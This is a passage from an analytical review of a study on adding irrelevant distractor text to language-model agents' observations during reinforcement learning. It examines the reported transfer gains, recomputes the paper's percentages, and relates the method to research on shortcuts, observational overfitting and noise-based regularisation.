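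These domains share one interface, so moving between them is a much smaller change than moving from a warehouse puzzle to a web shop. The researchers did not vary how much the agents had to read. They think the transfer comes from working habits, such as checking a result before declaring the task finished, and that accurate grading of the training tasks matters more than their variety. If they are right, agents trained in an environment could transfer well for reasons that neither of the Meta measures captures.

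Two studies from the company Surge AI test transfer between less similar tasks, using larger models. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, trained a model on 363 office tasks that involved no software engineering. Its score on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of fixing real software, rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. They used supervised training before reinforcement learning, so either may have contributed to the gain. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, used only reinforcement learning, on 1,700 coding tasks, and improved scores on all six outside coding benchmarks. Each study reports a single training run, and neither isolates the effect of observation length.

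Evidence on transfer from Sokoban is mixed. In *CAST*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on Sokoban and two other puzzle games, with a puzzle solver scoring each move, and reported that it transferred to ALFWorld and WebShop without further training. *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025) tested a Sokoban agent on FrozenLake, another small grid game, and concluded that transfer between games is difficult.

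These comparisons can't isolate the effect of long observations, because a shop, a kitchen and a puzzle also differ in other ways. Liu and colleagues describe their evidence as "indicative rather than conclusive". To test the hypothesis directly, they needed to change only one property of an environment. Observations are easy to lengthen, whereas planning complexity is hard to change without changing the task.

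## What happened when irrelevant text was added

Liu and colleagues used state randomisation to lengthen an environment's observations without changing its tasks. They trained agents in ALFWorld, WebShop and Sokoban from each of the two starting policies, once with clean observations and once with distractors, for six pairs of runs. They used SciWorld only for testing.

### The scores with and without distractors

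Each table entry gives the success rate in per cent after clean training, then after training with distractors. Brackets mark in-domain results. A dash marks SciWorld tests that the researchers left out because agents from Ckpt V1 almost never succeeded on them.

| Starting policy | Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ckpt V1 | (before training) | 25.8 | 34.4 | 12.5 | 3.1 |
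| | ALFWorld | (73.0 → 73.5) | 15.2 → 23.8 | 14.0 → 11.2 | – |
| | WebShop | 10.8 → 17.8 | (58.0 → 62.0) | 12.8 → 11.0 | – |
| | Sokoban | 20.5 → 21.2 | 15.0 → 24.8 | (48.5 → 49.2) | – |
| Ckpt V2 | (before training) | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| | ALFWorld | (82.5 → 78.5) | 30.5 → 30.3 | 9.8 → 11.0 | 10.0 → 12.5 |
| | WebShop | 17.0 → 25.8 | (67.0 → 66.0) | 9.0 → 11.8 | 13.8 → 15.5 |
| | Sokoban | 20.0 → 20.8 | 34.0 → 37.0 | (49.8 → 51.5) | 13.0 → 13.0 |

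Of the fifteen out-of-domain results, eleven rose, three fell and one did not change. The average went from 16.4% to 19.2%.

Four of the fifteen scores account for about four-fifths of that improvement. Starting from Ckpt V1, the WebShop score rose by 9.8 points for agents trained in Sokoban and by 8.6 for agents trained in ALFWorld. Agents trained in WebShop gained 8.8 points in ALFWorld from Ckpt V2 and 7.0 from Ckpt V1. The other eleven scores rose by an average of only 0.7 points.

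The effect varied by test environment. Scores rose by an average of 5.3 points in WebShop, 4.3 in ALFWorld and 1.4 in SciWorld, but did not improve on average in Sokoban. Scores fell in three cases. Two were in Sokoban, both with Ckpt V1, and the third was a drop of 0.2 points in WebShop, which is too small to mean anything.

### Checking the percentages

The researchers sum up each pair of runs in a single number, the out-of-domain change:

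change = (A − B) / B × 100%

For agents trained in WebShop from Ckpt V2, the out-of-domain success rates add up to 17.0 + 9.0 + 13.8 = 39.8 after clean training and 25.8 + 11.8 + 15.5 = 53.1 after training with distractors. The difference of 13.3 is 33.4% of 39.8, which is the figure in the paper.

The other two figures for Ckpt V2 also match the formula, but none of the three for Ckpt V1 does. For Ckpt V1, the formula gives 19.9% for ALFWorld, 22.0% for WebShop and 29.6% for Sokoban, while the paper's table lists 32.6%, 35.5% and 42.5%. The paper's main text gives yet another figure for Ckpt V1 on ALFWorld, 7.0%, apparently copied from the Ckpt V2 row.

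The three larger figures turn out to measure something else. Let S be the sum of the starting policy's success rates on the same tests. Then S − B is the skill that clean training cost the agent, and the share of that loss that state randomisation recovered is

share recovered = (A − B) / (S − B) × 100%

For agents trained in Sokoban from Ckpt V1, S is 60.2, B is 35.5 and A is 46.0. The share recovered, (A − B) / (S − B), is 10.5 / 24.7, or 42.5%, which matches the paper's figure. The ALFWorld and WebShop figures also match to within rounding. Liu and colleagues probably first used this measure, then changed the definition and recalculated only half the column.

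Another experiment in the same paper supports the same conclusion. The researchers also trained agents that chose actions without first writing out their reasoning, and they reported relative falls in out-of-domain performance of up to 234%, although a success rate can't fall by more than 100%. Six of the seven percentages in that experiment's table are correct, again to within rounding, if they are read as shares of the loss from ordinary training.

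The next table gives both measures for every pair of runs.

| Starting policy | Trained in | S (before training) | B (clean) | A (with distractors) | Change in the paper | Change by the formula | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ckpt V1 | ALFWorld | 46.9 | 29.2 | 35.0 | +32.6% | +19.9% | 33% |
| Ckpt V1 | WebShop | 38.3 | 23.6 | 28.8 | +35.5% | +22.0% | 35% |
| Ckpt V1 | Sokoban | 60.2 | 35.5 | 46.0 | +42.5% | +29.6% | 43% |
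| Ckpt V2 | ALFWorld | 70.4 | 50.3 | 53.8 | +7.0% | +7.0% | 17% |
| Ckpt V2 | WebShop | 54.0 | 39.8 | 53.1 | +33.4% | +33.4% | 94% |
| Ckpt V2 | Sokoban | 78.2 | 67.0 | 70.8 | +5.7% | +5.7% | 34% |

The mix-up doesn't change the direction of any result, but it distorts comparisons between the two starting policies. For agents trained in Sokoban, the paper's figures make state randomisation look more than seven times as effective from Ckpt V1 as from Ckpt V2 (42.5% against 5.7%). As shares of the points lost in clean training, the gains are 43% and 34%. The Ckpt V2 agents gained fewer points mainly because they had lost fewer in clean training.

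In their abstract for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, Liu and colleagues repeat the claim that richer observations improve robustness. The abstract gives no percentages, so it doesn't show which version of the figures they stand by.

Adding up scores also hides losses. Agents trained in ALFWorld from Ckpt V1 improved by 19.9% overall, but this total combines a large gain in WebShop with a loss in Sokoban, where their success rate fell by a fifth, from 14.0% to 11.2%. The researchers' claim that state randomisation "universally improves" out-of-domain performance from Ckpt V1 is therefore true for the summed scores but not for every individual test.

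### Could the gains be chance?

The researchers repeated each run with three random seeds, but their table does not show how much the results varied between seeds. A gain of less than a point in a single test could easily be noise.

The sums are better evidence because all six rose. If the distractors had no effect, each sum would be about as likely to fall as to rise, and all six would rise about once in 64 times. This is reasonably strong evidence of some benefit, though the six pairs are not fully independent because they share two starting policies and four sets of test tasks.

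A less visible problem is how Liu and colleagues chose the amount of text to add. They report that adding too little may not noticeably change out-of-domain performance, which means they had tried other amounts and looked at the out-of-domain scores. They published results for one amount in each setting. If those scores influenced which amount they published, the reported gains are somewhat too large. They advise developers to choose the amount by watching in-domain success, which would avoid the problem, but they do not say they chose every published amount that way.

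### Mostly a smaller loss

Training with distractors still left agents worse than the starting policy in fourteen of the fifteen out-of-domain results. On average, the starting policies succeeded 23.2% of the time. Training without distractors lowered this to 16.4%, while training with them lowered it to 19.2%, so adding distractors prevented about two-fifths of the loss.

The agents trained in Sokoban from Ckpt V1 are typical. The starting policy had a WebShop success rate of 34.4%. Training in Sokoban without distractors cut this to 15.0%. Adding distractors made the drop smaller, but the rate still fell to 24.8%.

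The exception is the ALFWorld score of the agents trained in WebShop from Ckpt V2, which rose from 21.9% before training to 25.8%. This may be a real gain in an environment they were not trained in, but the starting figure is imprecise. All the starting success rates are multiples of 1/128, so the researchers probably tested each starting policy on 128 attempts per environment. A policy with a true success rate of 25.8% would score 21.9% or lower in nearly one in five such tests.

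The same agents recovered 94% of their summed loss, as shown in the table above, but only because the gain in ALFWorld offset losses elsewhere. They remained 2.3 points below the starting policy in Sokoban and 2.5 points below it in SciWorld.

In the two cases where Sokoban scores fell from Ckpt V1, there had been no loss for distractors to prevent. Clean training in ALFWorld or WebShop had left the scores slightly above the starting policy's 12.5%, at 14.0% and 12.8%. With distractors, the scores ended slightly below 12.5%, at 11.2% and 11.0%. Both differences are small enough to be noise. Still, distractors helped most where clean training had lowered scores the most, and did not help where scores had not fallen.

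This limits what a developer can expect from the method, because training does not always damage skills in other environments. Xi and colleagues began with unmodified Qwen models and mostly saw gains in unseen environments, so state randomisation would have much less damage to prevent in agents like theirs. It might still add to their gains, but the Meta experiments do not test this, because both starting policies in those experiments had recently trained in some of the test environments.

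### The effect on the training environment

Agents trained with distractors generally learned the task at least as well as agents trained without them, even though distractors make a task harder to read. The table shows how many percentage points each agent gained in the environment it was trained in.

| Starting policy | Trained in | Gain, clean | Gain, with distractors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
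| Ckpt V1 | ALFWorld | 47.2 | 47.7 | +0.5 |
| Ckpt V1 | WebShop | 23.6 | 27.6 | +4.0 |
| Ckpt V1 | Sokoban | 36.0 | 36.7 | +0.7 |
| Ckpt V2 | ALFWorld | 60.6 | 56.6 | −4.0 |
| Ckpt V2 | WebShop | 28.7 | 27.7 | −1.0 |
| Ckpt V2 | Sokoban | 35.7 | 37.4 | +1.7 |

The average difference was a negligible +0.3 points. The only substantial drop was 4.0 points in-domain, for agents trained on ALFWorld from Ckpt V2. Those agents gained a total of 3.5 points across three other environments, an average of about 1.2 points per environment. A developer who cared mainly about household tasks would have done better without the distractors.

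In four of the six pairs, in-domain and summed out-of-domain performance both rose with distractors. For example, the agents trained in WebShop from Ckpt V1 learned more with distractors than without, and also kept more of their skill elsewhere. Slower learning can't explain this pattern, so the figures help to answer an objection to the comparison between environments, which was that agents that keep their old skills may simply have learned less.

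The distractors may still have kept the model closer to its starting point, since two models can reach the same in-domain success rate after very different amounts of internal change. The training code already computes a penalty for drifting from the reference copy, so comparing the drift in each pair of runs would be an easy way to check.

The researchers' figures give little support to their view that leaving half the rollouts clean protects in-domain performance. In-domain gains rose by an average of 1.7 points for the Ckpt V1 agents, which apparently had no clean rollouts, and fell by an average of 1.1 points for the Ckpt V2 agents, which did have them. The starting policies differ in other ways, so this does not show that clean rollouts are harmful.

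### What the experiment shows about cause

Liu and colleagues write that these results "causally validate the hypothesis" that the richness of an agent's observations helps determine how robust it is. The results support part of this claim.

Changing the observations within one environment rules out differences in rules, subject matter or difficulty as the explanation, which a comparison between environments cannot do. The agents in each pair start from the same weights and practise the same kind of task for the same reward, so if they differ reliably afterwards, the added text must be responsible. The six rising sums are decent evidence that inserting this text, in these amounts, makes agents built on this model keep more of their other skills.

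The researchers' recipes make observations longer, but they also change several other things, so the amount of content may not be what caused the difference.

One effect of adding distractors is that the observations vary more. An ALFWorld agent that returns to the same countertop normally reads much the same words each time, but with distractors it almost never reads the same observation twice. The eight rollouts that GRPO compares with one another also all contain different text. This would make it harder to memorise particular strings of words, whatever their length.

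The distractors also change the vocabulary. A clean Sokoban observation consists of walls, boxes, goals and coordinates. The distractors add sealed doors, leaking pipes, faded signs and rubble, so the agent keeps reading about ordinary objects while it learns to push boxes. This could help preserve its ability to handle text about kitchens and shops, whereas an equally long list of extra coordinates might not.

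Adding distractors also changes the position of the useful content. In ALFWorld, they are scattered through the observation, so the agent can't rely on finding what it needs in a fixed place. In Sokoban, they push the real list further from where the agent starts writing its answer.

The Meta results give a reason to doubt that length is the main cause. The ALFWorld recipe added by far the most text and the WebShop recipe the least, yet the WebShop agents improved more from both starting policies: 22.0% against 19.9% from Ckpt V1, and 33.4% against 7.0% from Ckpt V2. One or two extra lines on a page of search results are unlikely to have made WebShop much richer, as the researchers define richness. This comparison has the usual weakness of comparisons between environments, but if the hypothesis were right, one would expect the ALFWorld agents to have clearly improved more.

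If observation length drives transfer, ALFWorld with added text should transfer about as well as an environment whose observations were already long, such as Sokoban. This prediction did well in two of three tests and failed in the third, WebShop from Ckpt V2. At the lower setting, the added sentences bring the average ALFWorld observation to about 2,300 characters, compared with 3,114 in Sokoban. From Ckpt V2, clean Sokoban training led clean ALFWorld training by 3.0 points in SciWorld, and adding text to ALFWorld cut that lead to 0.5. In WebShop, the lead was 3.5 points before the text was added and 3.7 after. From Ckpt V1, where ALFWorld got more text, its agents went from level with the clean Sokoban agents in WebShop to 8.8 points ahead.

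By the stated formula, state randomisation improved out-of-domain performance by an average of 24% from Ckpt V1 and 15% from Ckpt V2. We cannot tell from these results how the warm-up that produced Ckpt V2 affects the benefit, because the researchers also used different settings for the two checkpoints. The noise volumes differed in ALFWorld and WebShop, and the probability of inserting distractors differed in all three environments. To separate these effects, the researchers would need to run both starting policies with the same settings.

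The Meta team intervened only on the richness of observations and did not test planning complexity, the other property in their hypothesis. In one of the few published comments on the study, *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) notes that the role of planning complexity therefore "remained correlational".

### The missing controls

A control run would keep some of the changes that the distractors introduce and remove the others. Several such controls would be easy to build because they require only different text in the same code.

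The simplest way to separate the effect of length from that of variety would be to insert the same sixteen sentences into every ALFWorld observation throughout training. This would add exactly as much length as random sentences do, and nearly the same vocabulary, but no variety. If agents trained this way kept as much skill as agents trained on random sentences, the case for length would be much stronger. If they kept no more than agents trained on clean text, variety would be the better explanation, and "state randomisation" would be a more accurate name than "state information augmentation".

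Filler text of the same length as the irrelevant text would test whether the content matters. The code could repeat a neutral sentence, such as "There is nothing else to report", as many times as necessary, giving the agent more to read but nothing to evaluate. This control is imperfect because a model can probably learn to skip a repeated sentence within a few training steps, so the test would be most informative if the filler worked.

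Observations can also be varied without making them longer. For example, when ALFWorld lists the objects on a countertop, the code could shuffle their order each turn or swap in different phrasings of equal length. If an agent benefited from this, it would not need irrelevant content.

Finally, the code could add relevant detail. When the agent has to find a cool mug, the observation might include the temperature of each mug in sight, which the agent could otherwise learn only by examining the mugs. This would raise the perceptual load with text the agent should attend to. Because this text changes the best action, it would make the task easier as well as lengthen the observation, and a fair comparison would have to account for that. Without a control of this kind, it is unclear whether the added content has to be irrelevant or whether any added content would have the same effect.

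*Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) uses similar controls. It trains agents to predict the environment's responses as well as their own actions, before a round of GRPO. The benefit of this training might come from learning what actions lead to, or just from seeing more text of that kind. To distinguish these explanations, the study also trains some agents on responses from unrelated attempts, and others on computer logs that match the real responses in length and format but are unrelated to the action. Liu and colleagues could have made a similar comparison by matching the length and format of their distractors while varying everything else.

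The study also doesn't compare distractors with other ways of preventing the same loss. The most obvious is a stronger penalty for drifting away from the reference copy, and others are stopping training earlier or mixing in a few tasks from elsewhere. The researchers set the penalty's coefficient to 0.01 in every environment. If a stronger penalty protected old skills equally well at the same in-domain success rate, there would be little reason to write word lists for each environment. A comparison would show whether each of these alternatives reduces in-domain performance more than distractors do.

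Success rates alone also can't show what the agents learned to do differently. Ritchie and colleagues compared a model's attempts at the same tasks before and after training on office work. On software problems, the trained model looked up a similar amount of material but repeated less of what it had read, and it ran a formal test in nearly twice as many attempts. A similar comparison for the Meta agents could show whether those trained with distractors are better at picking out useful details or still work the same way as before.

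The Meta team also did not report a test of resistance to distractors, even though the training most directly exercises that ability. Such a test would need only the existing agents and insertion code.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits. They call for experiments with more environments and model sizes, and for "more formal and causally grounded definitions" of their two measures. They describe the study as a test of whether richer observations help, and leave how best to construct distractors to later work. They do not discuss whether length, variety or vocabulary produced the gains.

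### Replications and related experiments

No one appears to have published a replication by December 2026, or a study that uses state randomisation as a baseline for a newer method, so the evidence for the technique still rests on six pairs of runs with one 8-billion-parameter model. Part of the reason may be that, as Xi and colleagues observe, most work on reinforcement learning for agents evaluates them mainly in-domain, where the benefit of state randomisation would not show up.

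Some later studies also train agents in messier conditions. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) applies domain randomisation to agents that call software tools. Its training examples include noisy text in users' requests and tool descriptions, which is close to what the Meta team did. But they also include extra tools that the agent should not use, misleading descriptions and temporary errors when a tool runs. These alter the available actions and how the environment responds, which state randomisation does not change.

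The closest independent evidence comes from Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Noise*. They trained two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, to serve simulated customers using software tools. During training, some customers were vague, inconsistent or long-winded, and some tools failed or returned incomplete, misleading or needlessly detailed results. The researchers compared these agents with others trained on clean interactions using GSPO, a relative of GRPO and the basis for their own method.

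The agents trained with noise did better on tests with similar noise in all twelve comparisons, which covered six kinds of service, such as retail, airlines and food delivery. Their average advantage was 3.8 points for the smaller model and 4.7 for the larger. They also improved on standard tests without noise. This result matters most here because it shows that training on disturbed observations can improve performance on clean ones, as the Meta researchers found.

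The study by Chen and colleagues is weak evidence that irrelevant text in particular improves robustness. Only the long-winded customers and the needlessly detailed results resemble distractors, and the agents were trained on these together with failures and falsehoods. Chen and colleagues suggest that the agents improved by learning to recover from errors, resolve ambiguities and adapt to unexpected outcomes. Irrelevant text, such as a mention of a painting above the stove, gives an agent no practice at any of these.

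## Why irrelevant content could change what an agent learns

Liu and colleagues explain their results by suggesting that distractors force the agent to work harder at picking out the useful parts of each observation, so it relies less on patterns peculiar to its training environment. They offer this as an intuition and leave the theory to future work.

The second step does not follow from the first, because an agent could learn to ignore invented bowls and still depend on every shortcut it would have learned without them. Older work on shortcuts in reinforcement learning helps show when added content would stop an agent from relying on them.

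### Overfitting to the observation

Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that succeed in training by relying on the wrong part of what they observe. In one example, they trained agents on 47 levels of the video game Sonic the Hedgehog, with rewards for moving to the right, and tested them on 11 others. A map of the pixels that most affected the agents' choices highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the corner. Their readings go up as the agent advances, so in a level it has practised, the agent can use them to tell what to do next. Agents that saw only the scoreboard still reached the full training reward.

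The researchers then covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training. Average reward on the unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with one type of network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another, or about 10%. The standard deviation between runs was 40, so the improvement is probably real.

The scoreboard is a spurious feature because it predicts the right action in training but not elsewhere. The Meta prompts for WebShop, Sokoban and SciWorld contain a similar feature, a count of the steps taken so far. A shopping agent might learn that it is usually time to buy by the fifth step. Inserting advertisements into the product pages would not change that count.

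Song and colleagues describe such cases with a simple model of the observation:

φ_θ(s) = h(f(s), g_θ(s))

Here s is the state and θ identifies the level. The function f produces features that mean the same thing in every level, such as the positions of enemies. The function g_θ produces features that depend on the level, such as background textures, and h combines the two. The rules and rewards are the same in every level, so if an agent does worse in new levels than in training levels, it must be relying on the features from g_θ.

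The model was tested on a linear control problem, in which the policy multiplies the observation by a matrix to get the action. The state had 100 dimensions by default. The observation contained one copy of the state, encoded the same way in every level, and a second copy spread over 1,000 dimensions by a random matrix that differed between levels. With only one training level, a policy can take any share α of the action from the first copy and the remaining 1 − α from the second and perform equally well. In a new level, only α = 1 is reliable, because the second copy is encoded differently there.

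In experiments, the gap between training and test performance grew roughly with the square root of the number of level-specific dimensions, so quadrupling the dimensions roughly doubled the gap. The researchers also proved a theorem about a one-step version of the problem, but the error term in that theorem does not grow this way.

This does not mean that distractors are harmful, because the extra dimensions in the control problem are a second encoding of the state and so predict the right action within a level. State randomisation draws its sentences at random, so they give the agent nothing to exploit.

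The theorem is more useful for showing that variation in the spurious features themselves reduces reliance on g. Each new level encodes g differently while f stays the same, so the policy learns to depend on f. If training starts from zero weights and covers m levels, the trained policy takes m/(m + 1) of the action from the invariant features, which is half with one level and ten-elevenths with ten. When the level-specific dimensions greatly outnumber the others, the policy's cost in new levels is about 1/(m + 1)² of the cost of doing nothing, or 25% after training on one level and less than 1% after ten.

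Reliance on g also depends on the network. In one test, agents saw only the level-specific features, so they could succeed only by memorising. One image network could memorise 30 levels but not 50, while a somewhat larger one with a different design could not memorise even two. These networks had fewer than a million parameters, so the exact figures are unlikely to apply to a language model with 8 billion.

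### A worked example

The difference between adding a distractor and disturbing a shortcut shows up in a problem with only a few numbers. A model has to predict x, which has mean 0 and variance 1. It observes x and also a spurious feature z, which always equals x in training. It predicts w_x·x + w_z·z, so its average squared error in training is

(1 − w_x − w_z)²

Any weights that sum to 1 give an error of zero. Gradient descent from zero updates both weights equally, so each ends at ½. If z is unrelated to x at test time but has the same variance, the error becomes (1 − w_x)² + w_z², which is 0.5 with these weights.

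Next, append a distractor u, a random number with mean 0 that is unrelated to x and z. The training error is now

(1 − w_x − w_z)² + w_u²·Var(u)

The new term drives w_u to zero and does not involve the other weights, so the model learns to ignore the distractor and relies on z as much as before.

If the noise e is added to z instead, the training error is

(1 − w_x − w_z)² + w_z²·Var(e)

This has only one minimum, at w_x = 1 and w_z = 0. Even a little noise is eventually enough, though training is slower with less noise. The table shows the weights each kind of training reaches and the error on clean inputs once z no longer matches x.

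| Change during training | Weight on x | Weight on z | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Append an unrelated u | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Add noise to z | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Add equal noise (variance 0.1) to x and z | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.5 |
| Add noise to x | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The last row shows that noise can make a model rely more on a spurious input, because the model shifts toward whichever input predicts the answer most cleanly. If distractors make the real contents of a page hard to find, an agent may learn to rely more on the step count, which is still easy to read.

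So merely appending distractors can weaken an existing shortcut only through some mechanism that the example leaves out. Such a mechanism could exist in a language-model agent, because the example assumes unlimited data and a separate fixed weight for each input, and neither assumption holds for that agent.

### Techniques that disturb the shortcut itself

*Network Randomization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2019) did the equivalent of adding noise to z. It passed 90% of the images through a layer of random filters before the agent saw them, and redrew the filters at every training iteration. The colours and textures therefore kept changing while the layout of the scene stayed the same. The other 10% were left clean because training only on randomised images can be difficult.

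They first tested the idea on an image classifier. All the dogs in its training photographs were bright and all the cats were dark, and in the test photographs the brightness was reversed. An ordinary network scored 40.3% on the test, worse than guessing, because it had learned to tell them apart by brightness. With the random layer, it scored 84.4%.

They then trained agents on a single level of CoinRun, a game in which the player runs and jumps to reach a coin, and tested them with new backgrounds. With the method, the success rate rose from 34.6% to 78.1%. The method also penalised the network for representing the clean and randomised versions of an image differently, but agents trained with the random layer alone still reached 76.7%.

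They also tested standard regularisation methods, which discourage a model from fitting its training data too closely. Agents trained with dropout, batch normalisation or a penalty on large weights succeeded between 25.3% and 34.1% of the time, no better than agents trained with none of them. The weight penalty may have failed because, as in the worked example, it shrinks the weights on x and z alike.

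The nearest equivalent for text would be to reword or shuffle the real observation, which the Meta recipes leave intact.

Changing which states the agent trains on can also break a shortcut. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a cross-shaped grid, where the agent starts at the end of one arm and has to reach the centre. Each of the four training versions has its own starting arm and background colour. An agent that always takes the best route sees each colour with only one correct action, so colour predicts the action perfectly. The paper's baseline agent learned all four versions but failed when the background was white.

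If the agent also practises from the other arms, each colour appears with all four actions, so colour no longer predicts which action to take. These extra states are irrelevant in the sense that an agent playing well in that version would never visit them. Agents trained on them did generalise to the white background.

The extra states can make an agent's estimates of future rewards less accurate. When Weltevrede and colleagues added random moves to an agent's data in a maze of four rooms, it performed slightly better in new mazes, but its estimates worsened because they depended on further estimates for situations it had rarely tried. Fitting wrong estimates can create new spurious links. To address this, the researchers began each episode with a random number of exploratory steps, discarded those steps and trained only on what followed. This agent generalised better than one that explored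 more of the maze throughout training. The researchers note that their results do not fully isolate the trade-off between exploring more and estimating accurately.

State randomisation with GRPO does not have this problem, because GRPO keeps no estimates of future reward. Added text could still bring a similar benefit by accident. An ALFWorld agent that goes to the sink because the added text mentions a nonexistent knife then has to practise continuing its task from there. This is speculative, because Liu and colleagues do not report which locations their agents visited.

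The inserted text can also create a new spurious link. One WebShop template begins with "Women" and ends with a warning that the product is probably unsuitable. This could teach an agent to avoid women's clothing, although real requests for women's clothing should counteract that effect.

### Shortcuts in language-model agents

The experiments with Sonic and CoinRun used small networks that learned from pixels. *Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports similar shortcuts in language-model agents trained with GRPO. The agents could search the web or run Python code. Their training set had 500 factual questions, which usually called for a search, and 500 mathematics problems, which usually called for Python. In each run, the researchers added a meaningless cue, such as a tag resembling a web-index label, to every question of one type.

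The agents then received mathematics problems with and without the cue. On a set of school-level problems, agents trained with the web-index tag searched needlessly in 40.1% of cases when the tag was present and 0.9% when it was absent. For agents trained without the tag, the difference was only 1.4 percentage points. Accuracy hardly changed, at 83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without it, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed the shortcut. Another cue, an instruction to put the answer between tags, reduced accuracy on the same problems by more, from 93.4% to 81.6%.

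The agents did not learn every available shortcut. Attaching programming cues to the mathematics problems led to few extra Python calls on factual questions. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because the agents barely improved at the mathematics. Their accuracy on it stayed between 45% and 50%, while their accuracy on the factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% in 30 training steps. The meaning of the cue also mattered, since programming cues attached to factual questions increased needless searches by at most 3.5 points.

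If shortcuts form mainly around skills an agent has learned well, the agents that improve most in training should be the most prone to them. That would fit the Meta finding that agents with the largest gains in their training domain tended to lose the most in other domains, though forgetting alone could produce the same pattern.

These results support one premise of the Meta explanation, that reinforcement learning can teach a language-model agent to depend on superficial features of its prompt. They do not show that adding random text would help. The cues were irrelevant text too, and they did harm because they always appeared with the same type of question. Yang and colleagues removed the shortcut by having another model judge each tool call and subtracting 0.5 from the reward for each call it judged unnecessary. Needless searches then fell to 0.3% or less, with or without the cue.

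### Irrelevant text as regularisation

A well-known result seems to offer appended distractors a way to work. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed that adding a little random noise to every input of a network has the same effect as adding a penalty to its training error. For a squared-error measure, the penalty is the noise variance η² multiplied by

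½ ∫ Σₖ Σᵢ (∂yₖ/∂xᵢ)² p(x) dx

where the yₖ are the network's outputs, the xᵢ are its inputs and p(x) is how often each input occurs. The penalty is large when small changes in the input cause large changes in the output, so noise encourages a smoother response.

Bishop's result does not transfer directly to state randomisation, because it concerns noise added to existing inputs, while state randomisation adds new ones. Even where the result applies, equal noise on every input does not single out the spurious inputs, as the fourth row of the table shows.

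Kobak, Lomond and Sanchez (2020), in *The Optimal Ridge Penalty for Real-world High-dimensional Data*, proved a result that looks closer to state randomisation because it concerns inputs that are appended. They studied linear regression with more inputs than training examples, where many sets of weights fit the data perfectly and the usual choice is the set with the smallest total size. Suppose that someone appends q columns of random numbers, each with variance λ/q. As q grows, the weights on the real inputs approach those of ridge regression, which adds the penalty

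λ Σᵢ wᵢ²

to the squared error. The proof depends on how similar the training examples are to one another. The random columns make each example more similar to itself by λ, and they add almost nothing to its similarity to the others. The ridge penalty changes the calculation in exactly this way.

In a simulation with 64 examples and 50 real inputs, adding about 200 random columns worked almost as well as the best ridge penalty. Adding a smaller number did harm, because the error rose as the total number of inputs approached the number of examples. Too much noise can also shrink the weights so far that the best correction is a negative penalty, which enlarges them again, according to *On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models* (2024).

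The theorem assumes that each example keeps the same random numbers throughout the fit. The model can then use those numbers to memorise part of the answer, which leaves less for the real inputs to explain. State randomisation does not meet this condition, because the Meta code draws new sentences at every turn. The model cannot use them to memorise anything, so, as in the worked example, the weight on u goes to zero and nothing else changes.

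Irrelevant content can strengthen a shortcut if the model uses it to memorise the cases where the shortcut fails. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) analyses data in which a spurious feature gives the right label for most examples and the wrong one for a minority. A model can rely on the spurious feature and use noise inputs to memorise the exceptions. If the exceptions are few, this takes smaller weights than relying on the genuine feature, which is also imperfect and leaves exceptions throughout the data. If a developer wrote one set of distractors for each task and reused it, the agent could memorise the set and use it to identify the task, so drawing new distractors each time is safer.

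Regularisation could still help explain why the Meta agents kept more of their old skills. If a linear model starts from already learned weights, the penalty in the theorem pulls it towards those weights instead of towards zero. A similar effect in a language model would reduce forgetting without weakening any shortcut. But the distractors were always new, so the theorem gives no reason to expect this effect, and Liu and colleagues report no measurements that could test for it.

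### Disrupted positional cues

An agent can come to rely on where useful text appears in its prompt. A shopping agent might learn that the best match is usually the first search result, and a household agent might learn that the objects it can pick up are always named in the second sentence.

Scattering distractors through the observation, as the ALFWorld recipe does, is equivalent to adding noise to z, where z is the position. Of the possible ways inserted text could change what an agent learns, this one most clearly disturbs an existing feature.

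This explanation cannot account for all the Meta results. The Sokoban agents also improved out of domain, even though their distractors came after the real list and left its order as predictable as before. Positional habits are also closely tied to the format of one environment, so it is not obvious why losing one in a simulated kitchen would help an agent on a shopping page.

Liu and colleagues did not vary where distractors appeared within an environment, so their results are not direct evidence for this route. A direct test would compare runs with ALFWorld sentences scattered through the observation to runs with the same sentences placed at the end.

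### Practice at selection

Liu and colleagues think irrelevant content could help by giving the agent practice at finding what matters. The worked example cannot show this effect because its linear model has a separate weight for each input, so learning to ignore u does not help it ignore any other distractor. A language model applies the same parameters to every word and uses the context to determine how much each one matters. Learning to ignore a cracked bowl while looking for a mug might therefore make it better at ignoring anything unrelated to its goal.

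Distractors can change what an agent learns only if they sometimes cause mistakes, because GRPO trains the agent only on differences in reward between rollouts of the same task. If all eight rollouts ignore an advertisement, the agent learns nothing from it.

The WebShop agents saw few distractors, which were labelled, and probably ignored most of them from the start. They still improved more out-of-domain than the ALFWorld agents, which suggests that distractors don't help mainly by giving agents practice at selecting relevant information.

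The agents' own reasoning could provide better evidence. The Meta prompts include an instruction to reason in writing before each action, so a researcher could count how often the agent mentions inserted objects early and late in training. It would be more important to check whether any change carries over to a different environment. If an agent trained with distractors in ALFWorld also spent less of its reasoning on unsuitable products in WebShop than one trained on clean text, that would suggest it had learned a general skill. The idea is plausible but has not yet been tested in the Meta agents.

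### From shortcuts to forgetting

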